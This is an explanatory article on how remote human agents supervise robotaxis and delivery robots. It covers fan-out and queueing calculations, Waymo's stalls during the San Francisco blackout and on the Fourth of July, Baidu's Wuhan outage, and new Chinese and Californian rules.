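On East Oltorf Street, Waymo's software steered the car, but the car set off because a person had told it that the bus's signals were off. Koopman argues that such a person shares responsibility for the driving. He describes a similar case in San Francisco, where a Waymo assistant told a car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, which led to a mishap with a vehicle that had right of way, though nobody was seriously hurt. Koopman says that whoever decides to enter a junction against a red light normally counts as the driver.

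Koopman would therefore call any remote assistance today that involves moving the vehicle "driving". In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he says that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", although they are not full teleoperators. On this view, regulators should care about the assistants' qualifications just as they care about those of other drivers. But he does not want companies to blame every crash on poorly protected staff, especially those who live in another country.

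The companies reply that the vehicle does the driving. Waymo's staffing figures support this if driving means moment-to-moment control. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly trips Waymo was providing in February 2026. They therefore can't have been steering the cars for most of the way. Waymo also paid the testing company TÜV SÜD for an outside audit, which found that its practices fitted the industry's definition of remote assistance. But that definition depends on who controls the vehicle's motion, and driving also includes decisions such as whether to pass a school bus.

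Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends the companies' view, compares remote assistance to air traffic control. A controller can also send an aircraft into danger without touching its controls, so under this comparison assistants could still have some responsibility for safety. The comparison also suggests more supervision than Waymo provides, because a controller follows each flight, while Waymo's agents see a car only when it requests help. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers for the same reason.

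The companies also say that their vehicles can refuse bad advice. Waymo's cyclist video shows a car delaying a manoeuvre that could have caused a collision. But in Austin and San Francisco, the cars accepted false answers about a signal, so the ability to refuse is not a dependable safeguard when an agent misreads a signal. Those two cases do not show how often this happens, because a car that rejects a wrong answer usually causes no incident to report. The companies could support a stronger claim by deliberately giving their cars wrong answers in simulation or on a closed course, and publishing how many the cars accept.

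A driverless vehicle can sometimes stay safe without help, but once stopped it can endanger other people. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes the aftermath of a shooting in Austin, when a police officer had to get into a Waymo car and drive it out of the way because Waymo's remote agents could not drive it. The car itself would probably have been safer if nobody had answered, since it had already stopped.

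The shooting is a stronger argument for limited remote driving than a passenger stuck in a car park would be, because an ambulance may not be able to wait for a field crew. But an emergency scene is also hard to drive through remotely, with people running across the road and objects that the cameras may not show clearly. Tesla's operators hit a fence, a barricade and a stump in much calmer conditions. Giving police officers an easy way to move the car themselves avoids the network delay and lets them see the scene directly, but it takes an officer away from other work.

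Senator Edward J. Markey wants Congress to set standards for where remote assistants work, how long signals may take, what qualifications staff need, and what companies must report, according to his office. Rules on location and delay would probably not have prevented the Austin incident, because the agent was already in the United States and would have seen the same stop arms over a faster connection. Requiring companies to report agents' wrong answers would be more useful, particularly if they also had to report whether the vehicle accepted them. Regulators could then tell whether mistakes like the one in Austin are rare or happen every day.

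## How many robots can one person supervise?

How many robots one person can supervise depends mainly on how long each robot works between calls for help and how long each call takes. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* expresses this as a formula. *Neglect time* is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to handle one robot's request. *Fan-out* is the most robots one person can keep working.

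Take a delivery robot that works for 30 minutes, needs a minute of help, and then works for another 30. Each cycle lasts 31 minutes and uses one minute of the operator's time, so the robot needs 1/31 of a person, and one person could keep 31 of them going. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The extra one is the robot that the operator is helping while the other 30 work.

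Better software and better displays can raise fan-out equally. If the robot works for an hour between calls instead of half an hour, fan-out rises from 31 to 61. It also rises to 61 if the robot still works for half an hour but a clearer display cuts each call to 30 seconds. But improving one of these times can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that works alone for long periods once someone has described its world and task in formal logic. Writing that description could take so long that the operator would be better off with a simpler robot. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the robot then gets less done.

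Neglect time depends on the place as well as the robot. The same robot might work unattended for 30 minutes in a quiet suburb but only 10 on a market street, which would cut its fan-out from 31 to 11.

Interaction time is hard to measure because much of it is thinking, and an observer can't tell whether an operator staring at a screen is working on a problem or daydreaming. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving the operator more robots than anyone could handle and measuring the fan-out, which is the average number of robots working at once. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, solve the equation for interaction time. If 11 robots are working on average, and each works for 30 minutes between interactions, the interaction time is 30 ÷ (11 − 1) = 3 minutes, even if the operator touched the controls for only one of those minutes.

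Operators also do not always wait for a robot to signal for help. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the operator thinks it can. An operator who doesn't trust a robot that can work alone for 30 minutes, and checks it every 10, can handle 11 of them, not 31. An operator who trusts it too much leaves it idle. Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots one person can handle.

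### Why 31 robots are too many

With exactly 31 robots, the operator is busy every minute of the shift, and calls must arrive one at a time, a minute apart, for no robot to wait. If two calls arrive together, one robot waits, and the operator can't use an earlier free minute to make up for the delay.

Real calls are irregular. If the lengths of the working periods and calls vary randomly around the same averages, only about 27 of the 31 robots are working at any moment. A robot waits an average of about four minutes before the operator starts on its one-minute problem. With 23 robots, the operator is busy about 70% of the time and the average wait falls to 1.7 minutes.

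Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones), cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. An operator with 31 robots is therefore likely to make more mistakes, as well as keep robots waiting.

Cummings and Mitchell correct the formula by adding two kinds of waiting to the interaction time. A robot may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator has lost track of the situation and hasn't noticed that it needs attention, which can last from seconds to minutes. The corrected formula is:

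fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queue wait + awareness wait) + 1

One operator can supervise 31 robots if each works alone for 30 minutes and then needs one minute of attention. If each robot also waits a minute in the queue and another minute for the operator to notice it, the number falls to 30 ÷ 3 + 1 = 11.

Cummings and Mitchell tested this with a simulated mission in which one person supervised four drones attacking air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, while the operator changed plans when something unexpected happened and carried out some critical actions by hand, such as arming and firing the weapons. Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and most of the delay came from the operator's loss of awareness of the situation. In a highly automated version, the system went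 ahead unless the operator objected. That should have removed most of the queueing, but loss of awareness alone still cut the prediction by 36%.

The correction underestimates fan-out for robots that can safely wait, because it counts their time in the queue as if the operator had spent it. In the example with 31 robots and random calls, 27 still get their work done despite the long waits. A company may accept a four-minute delay that makes a grocery delivery late, but a drone running out of fuel can't wait that long. Fan-out therefore needs a limit on waiting, which depends on what happens to a robot when nobody responds.

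With older robots, one person could sometimes supervise only a few because regaining awareness of each robot's situation took time. Scholtz (2004), in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, used data on semi-autonomous vehicles in desert and woodland. She counted both the time to understand the situation and the time to intervene, and concluded that one operator could feasibly control two vehicles.

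### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Robotaxi companies send each request for help to whichever agent is free, rather than giving each agent a fixed set of cars, so it is more useful to calculate the workload for the whole team. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents and 3,000 cars. The companies do not publish detailed figures on requests for help, so this example uses invented rates, in which each car drives for an hour on average and then needs a one-minute answer.

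Each car then makes one request every 61 minutes, so the fleet makes 3,000 ÷ 61, or about 49 requests a minute. An agent can answer one a minute, so on average 49 of the 70 agents, or 70%, are busy. Fan-out gives the same result, because it is 61 for these cars and each agent has about 43 cars, which is 70% of 61.

At that level, almost nobody waits. If requests arrive at random, about one in 300 finds every agent busy, and then it waits about three seconds. But waits grow steeply as the team gets busier, especially for someone working alone:

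| Share of time agents are busy | Average wait with one agent | Average wait with 70 agents sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 minute | Practically none |
| 70% | 2 minutes 20 seconds | Practically none |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.5 seconds |
| 95% | 19 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 99% | 99 minutes | 77 seconds |

These waits assume that requests keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue gets. But a robot that is already waiting makes no new requests, so real waits are shorter, especially in a small fleet. If requests come at random, the operator with 31 robots is busy about 89% of the time, but the average wait is four minutes, about half what the table implies.

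The steep rise comes from the time it takes to clear a backlog. Suppose one difficult call puts a lone agent ten minutes behind. If new requests fill 70% of the agent's time, the other 30% goes to the backlog, which takes about 33 minutes to clear. If new requests fill 95%, clearing it takes 200 minutes, and another difficult call will probably come before then.

A large team does better than a lone agent because random variations partly cancel out. When the team expects 49 requests in a minute, the actual number typically varies by about seven, or 14%. A lone agent with the same workload expects 0.7 requests in a minute and could easily get none or two. A difficult call also occupies only one of the team's 70 agents, while a lone agent can't handle any other requests until it ends.

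But pooling can slow agents down, because each request may come from a car they have never seen before, on an unfamiliar street, and they have to work out what is going on. If that lengthens the average answer from 60 seconds to 80, the same 70 agents are busy 93% of the time. The cars still wait only a few seconds, but the agents are well past the level at which operators performed worse. Waymo also can't pool all its agents, because not every agent is certified for every kind of request.

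A growing fleet can use up the spare capacity quickly. By October 2026 Waymo had around 4,000 to 4,500 cars. With the same 70 agents and the same invented rates, 4,000 cars would keep the agents busy 94% of the time, with an average wait of about seven seconds. At 4,500 cars, requests would at first arrive faster than the agents could answer them. The queue would grow until the average wait was a little over three minutes, then level off only because waiting cars make no new requests. Waymo may well have hired more agents or reduced the number of requests. But a manager who saw no queue at 3,000 cars could not assume the queue would be short at 4,500.

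The example also assumes that requests are independent. But a power cut or a flood can make hundreds of cars request help at once, so an average over the day is little use in those cases.

### One commander and a hundred robots

In OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, teams sent large groups of drones and ground robots on missions at urban training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied one team's swarm commander during the final field exercise. A heterogeneous swarm contains different kinds of robot.

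The researchers used an algorithm to estimate the commander's overall workload from five components, including mental and physical effort. The estimate frequently crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions, often in difficult conditions. Adams and her colleagues concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots.

The ratio is possible because the commander can give an order such as "watch this building" to a whole group, while software decides which robot goes where. If an order to 20 robots takes two minutes, the commander spends six seconds per robot. But a broken robot may need individual attention. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that operators who see only a summary of the swarm often still want access to single robots to diagnose faults.

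Completing the mission is also a lenient standard. A swarm can lose several robots and still find what it was looking for, but a robotaxi company can't make up for one dangerous mistake with 99 good trips. Frequent overload may be acceptable for a commander during an exercise that lasts a few hours, but a permanent job shouldn't depend on it. One team's commander also doesn't show how many robots an average employee could supervise.

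Counting only the swarm commander leaves out the rest of the team. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided its work after five large field experiments. The swarm commander set objectives and changed the plan, while a swarm operator commanded the swarm directly. The team also had a swarm health engineer, a field operations officer and field support staff. With one person in each of those five roles, 100 robots would mean 20 per person, which is still a high ratio but closer to the staffing a company would have to pay for.

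### What 99.2% means in Seoul

According to several news reports in December 2026, delivery robots in Seoul travelled 99.2% of the way without human help. The figure comes from a 2 December announcement by Woowa Brothers, the company that runs the robots and the Baemin food delivery app, not from an independent study.

*Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that one operator can oversee more than 20 robots, compared with two or three when the service started in February 2025. Baemin began with four robots around a grocery depot in the Gangnam district. It now has more than 20, which work 14 hours a day and drive more than 7,000 kilometres a month by themselves, up from 56.

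The headline refers to journeys, but the figure in the article is for distance. If 99.2% of journeys needed no help, a person would step in on one delivery in 125. Robots that cover 99.2% of their distance without help could still need a person on every delivery. On a two-kilometre trip, the remaining 0.8% is 16 metres, about enough to get round a parked van. The share would be the same if a person drove the robot for 160 metres on one in ten such trips.

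If the 99.2% applies to a recent month, people were involved in about 56 kilometres of travel, which happens to be as far as the robots drove by themselves in a month at launch. How often the robots needed help depends on how far they moved each time:

| Average distance per intervention | Interventions a month | Interventions an hour, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 28,000 | 67 |
| 10 metres | 5,600 | 13 |
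| 100 metres | 560 | 1.3 |

Woowa has not published the distances, so any of these rows could be right. If one operator covers the whole fleet and each intervention takes a minute, the top row is impossible because it would require 67 minutes of work an hour. Even that row leaves out some work. When a robot stops so that an operator can confirm a crossing is clear, the confirmation takes a minute of the operator's attention but adds nothing to the distance under human control.

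Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, goes too far in the other direction by claiming in a headline that remote staff steer the robot through every crosswalk. Nothing in Lee's account of the announcement supports this.

Woowa's one figure on frequency is that interventions per delivery have fallen to roughly an eighth of their initial level. That is progress, but Woowa did not give the initial level. The same ratio could describe a fall from eight interventions per delivery to one, which would still leave the operator busy, or from 0.8 to 0.1, which would not.

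The total number of interventions has almost certainly risen. Monthly autonomous distance grew 125-fold and the average distance per order grew by 17%, so the robots now make about 107 times as many deliveries as at launch. Each delivery needs an eighth as many interventions, so the total is about 13 times as high. The increase is smaller if people did much of the driving in the first months, but the total would have fallen only if they did more than nine-tenths of it.

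Woowa increased the number of robots each operator can cover by changing the operator's job. *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026) reports that each operator at first had to watch two or three robots on a screen continuously, but covered ten or more by April 2026. Lee explains that operators now get a specific task when a robot needs help and no longer watch every robot all the time. At launch, operators probably spent most of their day watching robots that didn't need help.

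The 20 robots are also not usually all moving at once. At an average of 5 km/h, which is a guess, 7,000 kilometres takes 1,400 hours. Spread over 14 hours a day for a month, that means only three or four robots would be moving at a time, on average. The others may be charging or waiting for an order. An operator might find 20 robots much harder to supervise if all of them were out on the street during a dinner rush.

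### Answering calls and watching for trouble

Fan-out applies only to robots that can detect when they need help. A robot that drives towards a flight of steps without detecting a problem won't call for help.

Olsen and Goodrich had trouble measuring neglect time because a robot can head quickly towards its goal while entering a dead end, so its own measure of progress shows no problem. In their experiments, people often saw the problem and stepped in before the robot detected it. If nobody had been watching, the robot would have seemed to have a longer neglect time and a higher fan-out, only because its mistake took longer to discover.

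The formula gives absurd answers for rare, silent errors. If a robot makes one such error every 1,000 hours and a person needs one minute to correct it, neglect time is 60,000 minutes and fan-out is 60,001. The operator would have time to correct the errors, but couldn't watch 60,001 robots to find out which ones were making them.

An operator who supervises robots by watching screens has to look at every robot, including those working properly. If the operator spends three seconds on each of 20 screens, a full round takes a minute, and a fault that starts at a random moment goes unseen for 30 seconds on average. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 45 metres in that time. An operator who has to look at each robot at least every six seconds can watch only two.

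Making the robots more reliable doesn't raise this limit. If the software makes errors half as often, an operator who answers calls can cover about twice as many robots, but one who watches still has to look at each robot every six seconds. Watching may even get harder, since people pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails.

Hunt and colleagues tested how well people notice a silent failure in a swarm. They showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. Between two and four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished, and at the end the volunteer had to name its colour. The volunteers also rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. In one study, 16 people saw 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two between clips. In the other, 18 people saw 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16.

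Small changes in the number of drones made little difference to accuracy. When the number changed by eight, people were less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease than in clips where it had stayed the same. Compared with no change, people tended to rate the same number of drones as equally or more demanding after a small decrease, as though some of the earlier strain remained. After a small increase, they tended to rate it as equally or less demanding. Both effects on workload ratings disappeared after large changes, which Hunt and colleagues attribute to a kind of mental reset.

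That explanation is tentative. With so few volunteers, noise could also have hidden an effect. The clips were short, and the volunteers, unlike a fleet operator, knew that a drone would vanish in every one. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could often detect a missing drone automatically. The experiment is more useful as a warning to companies that move robots between operators during a shift. An operator who suddenly gets eight more robots to watch may miss things they would have caught with a steady number.

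The supervision ratios reported for different systems make more sense once they are sorted by what the person does:

| System | Robots per person | The person's main job |
|---|---|---|
| Woowa's delivery robots at launch | 2–3 | Watching continuously |
| Google DeepMind's office robots | 3–5 mobile, or up to 8 fixed | Watching, and controlling an arm when needed |
| Woowa's delivery robots in December 2026 | More than 20 | Answering calls |
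| Waymo in February 2026 | About 43 | Answering calls |
| The OFFSET swarm | About 100 | Giving orders to groups |

Quicker operators and better screens are not enough to move a company from the top of this table to the bottom. Once operators only answer calls, something else has to catch the failures that robots don't report, unless the robots are so slow and light that their mistakes do little harm. A separate system might check for these failures, or the robot might learn to call for help sooner. A six-wheeled grocery robot on a pavement may be slow and light enough to do without these safeguards, but a robotaxi isn't. Its software has to catch nearly all of its own dangerous mistakes before 43 cars per agent is a safe ratio, however short the queue is.

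## What happens when many robots need help at once?

When many robots run into the same problem, such as a power cut or a flood, their requests for help arrive together. A team that answers calls within seconds on an ordinary day can fall far behind on these *correlated requests*. The best-documented case happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights.

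### The blackout in San Francisco

In January 2026, a Waymo representative declined to tell the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed some figures in a written reply to the commission. The city responded with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on records from emergency dispatchers, fire crews and transit staff.

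Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car needed outside help to continue, such as an answer from a remote agent. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on autonomously. The same car could stop more than once, so some later accounts that mention more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis are actually counting stops.

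Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each driver halts and then takes a turn. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote agent that it can go, and it waits at the junction until it gets an answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts.

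On 20 December the signals began to fail around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and the agents fell behind. Cars all over the area were sending almost the same request, but the agents had to answer each one separately. The waiting cars added to the congestion, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended rides and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

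The number of stops is only a rough measure of the harm these checks did. Waymo points out that some cars stopped because of other drivers or ordinary congestion, but a car that waited 90 seconds for an answer isn't counted.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may help a car that still can't move because the robotaxi in front of it is also waiting for help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suspected that companies are poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. That can make delays grow beyond what the shortage of agents alone would cause.

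Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's managers took almost an hour to suspend rides after the surge began, and fewer cars on the street would have meant fewer requests for help. But Waymo had also designed the cars to wait in the road, and stopping in the middle of a junction is not necessarily safe. Smith writes that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation.

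### Emergency crews on hold

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold. One lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself.

A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. City staff asked the company at 5:28 to move the car, and called again at 5:55 to ask when a field crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. At 5:53, a dispatcher who had called about it was still on hold, 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

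The backlog doesn't explain every obstruction. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo that was in the way of other fire engines, more than two hours before the surge in requests.

SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the incidents, stalled Waymos blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because a company can stop accepting passengers immediately but still has to move the cars that are already stuck. The city believes its count is much too low, because staff were dealing with the emergency instead of filling in reports.

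Waymo told city legislators in March that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The hotline calls should have been much easier to keep up with than the cars' requests. Thirty-one calls in five hours is about one every ten minutes. If the calls came at random and each took five minutes to handle, three people with no other duties could have answered about 98% of them immediately.

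The hotline has also failed when there was no blackout. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### How a surge swamps 70 agents

In the earlier queue example, 3,000 cars each drove for an hour on average and then needed a one-minute answer, which kept 49 of 70 agents busy. Suppose a blackout makes 829 of those cars need an answer after every five minutes of driving. These rates are invented too.

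If no car had to wait, each of the 829 cars in the blackout would make a request every six minutes, and each of the other 2,171 would still make one every 61 minutes. Together they would make about 174 requests a minute (829 ÷ 6 + 2,171 ÷ 61), but 70 agents can answer only 70 a minute. If the power failed everywhere at once, more than 400 cars would be waiting within five minutes.

The queue eventually levels off because waiting cars make no new requests. If the average wait is *W* minutes, a car in the blackout makes a request every 6 + *W* minutes and a car elsewhere every 61 + *W* minutes. The queue stops growing when the requests match what the agents can answer:

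829 ÷ (6 + *W*) + 2,171 ÷ (61 + *W*) = 70

With *W* = 14, the left side is 41.5 + 28.9 = 70.4, so the average wait settles just above 14 minutes. About 580 of the 829 cars in the blackout are then waiting for an answer at any moment. About 410 cars in places where the lights still work are also waiting, because all the cars share one queue.

The example probably exaggerates the surge, since the 829 cars were not all in the blacked-out area at once. But if only half had been there, and had requested help at the same rate, the wait would still have settled at about seven minutes.

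A company that staffs for average demand can't predict such a surge from its records. A jump from 49 requests a minute to 174 is 18 times the usual random variation, so it would almost never happen by chance. A five-hour surge would also barely change the average, adding only about 0.15% to the year's total even if the company could answer every request.

A large team also loses its usual advantage in a blackout, because the cars all need help at the same time. If the fleet and the staff both doubled, and the blackout affected the same share of the fleet, twice as many cars would be stopped in the road and the average wait would still be 14 minutes.

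### The night Wuhan's robotaxis stopped

On 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Police said nobody was injured, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

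Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into fast traffic and called the police. Some reached the company much faster than others. One passenger pressed the car's SOS button after a ten-minute wait and got through within seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The agent blamed a network fault, offered a refund and let the passenger get out. Another passenger pressed the button repeatedly, but the system hung up each time. That passenger had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

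A third passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated ring road when his car stopped. Customer service did not answer his calls, and after about half an hour he got an automated message in the car about a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. A trip that normally takes 20 minutes took him almost two hours, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026).

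The police's preliminary explanation was a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with the company's central systems than suffered a fault in their driving software. A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states this as fact and adds that the cars were programmed to stop where they were when they lost the connection. That explanation is probably right, and it fits the messages about a network fault. But in September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not published the cause or said what it had fixed.

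### When more supervisors would not help

One way to tell a surge from a common fault is to ask whether the robots would have started moving again if each had received a correct answer immediately. Most of San Francisco's waiting cars would have, since they drove on when their answers finally came, so more agents would have helped. If Wuhan's cars had lost their link, extra agents could not have reached them.

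Lost communications are one fault that can affect many cars at once. A bad software update or a wrong map can also disable every car that receives it, and an agent who can send those cars advice may still be unable to repair them.

The distinction isn't always clear. Lu's car moved after he got a response, so at least that car could drive by then. A common fault can also cause a surge of calls from stranded passengers. Even if extra staff couldn't have moved any of the cars in Wuhan, they could have told passengers what was happening and whether to stay inside.

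A car without a link has to reach a safe place by itself or wait for a field crew. If 20 crews each needed half an hour to reach and move a car, they would take two and a half hours to clear 100 cars, and longer if the stalled cars had blocked the roads. Pulling over without help is much better, and Zhu said the Wuhan cars should ideally have done so.

China plans to require something similar. A draft national standard completed in June 2026 requires a car's onboard systems to handle unstable communications or a failure of remote assistance, according to 数智研究社. People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported that the government released the standard in August and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

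### China's halt on new permits

The outage quickly affected Baidu's competitors. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new robotaxi licences. Its unnamed sources said companies could not add cars, start new test projects or expand to new cities, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Regulators also told local governments to review safety. Existing services could continue, except Baidu's in Wuhan, which stopped during the investigation.

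The halt lasted about three months. China gradually resumed issuing licences after the review ended in late June, and one of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). In October the carmaker Xpeng announced a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

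Baidu's own cars reappeared in Wuhan in July, some with safety drivers. By early August, passengers could order rides again in three districts away from the busiest parts of the city. Starting with safety drivers and easier roads is reasonable. But without a published cause, people in Wuhan can't tell whether Baidu has fixed the fault or only reduced the number of cars the fault could stop.

### Fewer questions or more agents

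The most direct way to handle a surge of similar requests is to give the cars the answer in advance. Waymo can now mark an area as having a power outage, so its cars can account for the dark traffic signals and request help less often. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. A Waymo director told city legislators that in a region-wide outage, the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

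In the invented example, this works better than doubling the staff:

| Change | Average wait in the blackout | Average wait elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None (70 agents, one queue) | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Reserve 45 of the 70 agents for cars elsewhere | 27 minutes | Practically none |
| Double the staff to 140 agents | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Cars in the blackout drive for half an hour between requests | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |

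But a fleet-wide instruction replaces many separate judgements with one, so a mistake in it affects every car that follows it. Police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the San Francisco blackout. A car that treats every dark signal as a four-way stop still has to notice the officer, now without an agent's check. The instruction also has to reach the cars, and it covers only the problem somebody anticipated, so an instruction about dark signals doesn't help in a flood.

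Surge staffing covers more kinds of problem, because people can answer unexpected questions. But it is hard to get enough trained people to their desks in time. In the example, the queue builds within minutes, and the company would need at least 174 agents to keep up. If it kept that many on duty all year, fewer than a third would be busy on an average day.

At the March hearing, Waymo said it had systems to increase the number of agents when demand rises. It could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo has also created a way to rank urgent problems, so a car blocking an ambulance can get help before one that is late for a passenger. Ranking does not add capacity, as the second row of the table shows.

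### Thirty seconds to answer, two minutes to give an order

California passed a law on emergency contact with driverless-vehicle companies in 2024, but its main requirements took effect only on 1 July 2026. The law (Counsel Stack, *California § 38751*, 2024) requires these companies to run a free emergency line whenever their vehicles are on public roads. A person must answer within 30 seconds and have "situational awareness" of all the company's vehicles. Robotaxis must also have a two-way voice device so that a firefighter standing next to one can reach a person just as fast.

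The person who answers must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Because these are alternatives, a company can apparently comply by answering promptly and letting a firefighter drive the car away, although San Francisco officials have complained that this turns emergency crews into roadside assistance. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved during the blackout, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

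A quick answer would have saved the dispatchers hours on hold, but it might not have got the ambulance past the car any sooner. The city first called 14 minutes after the ambulance set out, and a field crew might still have been far away.

Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic order to keep its vehicles out of an area. The company then has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid the area, though the vehicles may take longer to clear the streets. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that the company can face permit restrictions if vehicles already inside don't leave or others enter.

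An order like this works best before a road becomes blocked, because a car boxed in by traffic cannot turn round. The order also cannot reach a car that has lost its link.

The department will not renew a robotaxi company's permit, or let it expand to new areas or conditions, unless the company certifies that it meets the communication and access duties. But the public may still learn little about the next blackout. The state's new immobilisation reports cover only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away, which leaves out more than 96% of the stops on 20 December. The utilities commission collects data on stops that end with the car driving on, but Waymo claims confidentiality for the stop data in its regular reports, even though it released its December figures voluntarily.

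### The Fourth of July

The new duties had been in effect for three days when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the 4 July fireworks. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped public shuttle buses. Entrepreneur reported that some people were stuck behind the cars for more than three hours.

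After its robotaxis stalled on July 4, Waymo blamed severe congestion and unplanned road closures. Some cars drove off once the traffic cleared, but others ran out of battery and had to be towed, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). An agent can give a car a new route but can't move one with a flat battery. A company that expects long delays therefore has to monitor the batteries as well as the queue of help requests, and bring cars in while they can still drive.

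The blackout update would have helped little that night, because the problem was crowds and closed roads, not dark signals. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that it had worked closely with the city's emergency operations centre and that its roadside crews had quickly removed the cars. Neither the company nor the city appears to have published how long the agents took to answer, whether the hotline met its 30-second limit, or whether officials ordered the fleet out of the area. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the company failed to meet its new duties or met them and the cars got stuck anyway.

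The city holds a fireworks show every Fourth of July, so the road closures around it are predictable. Entrepreneur reported that a federal regulator made a similar point in a letter that month, which said that emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases". Waymo can fairly say that few cities see crowds like the one at the fireworks on an ordinary evening, and that its cars have coped with other large events.

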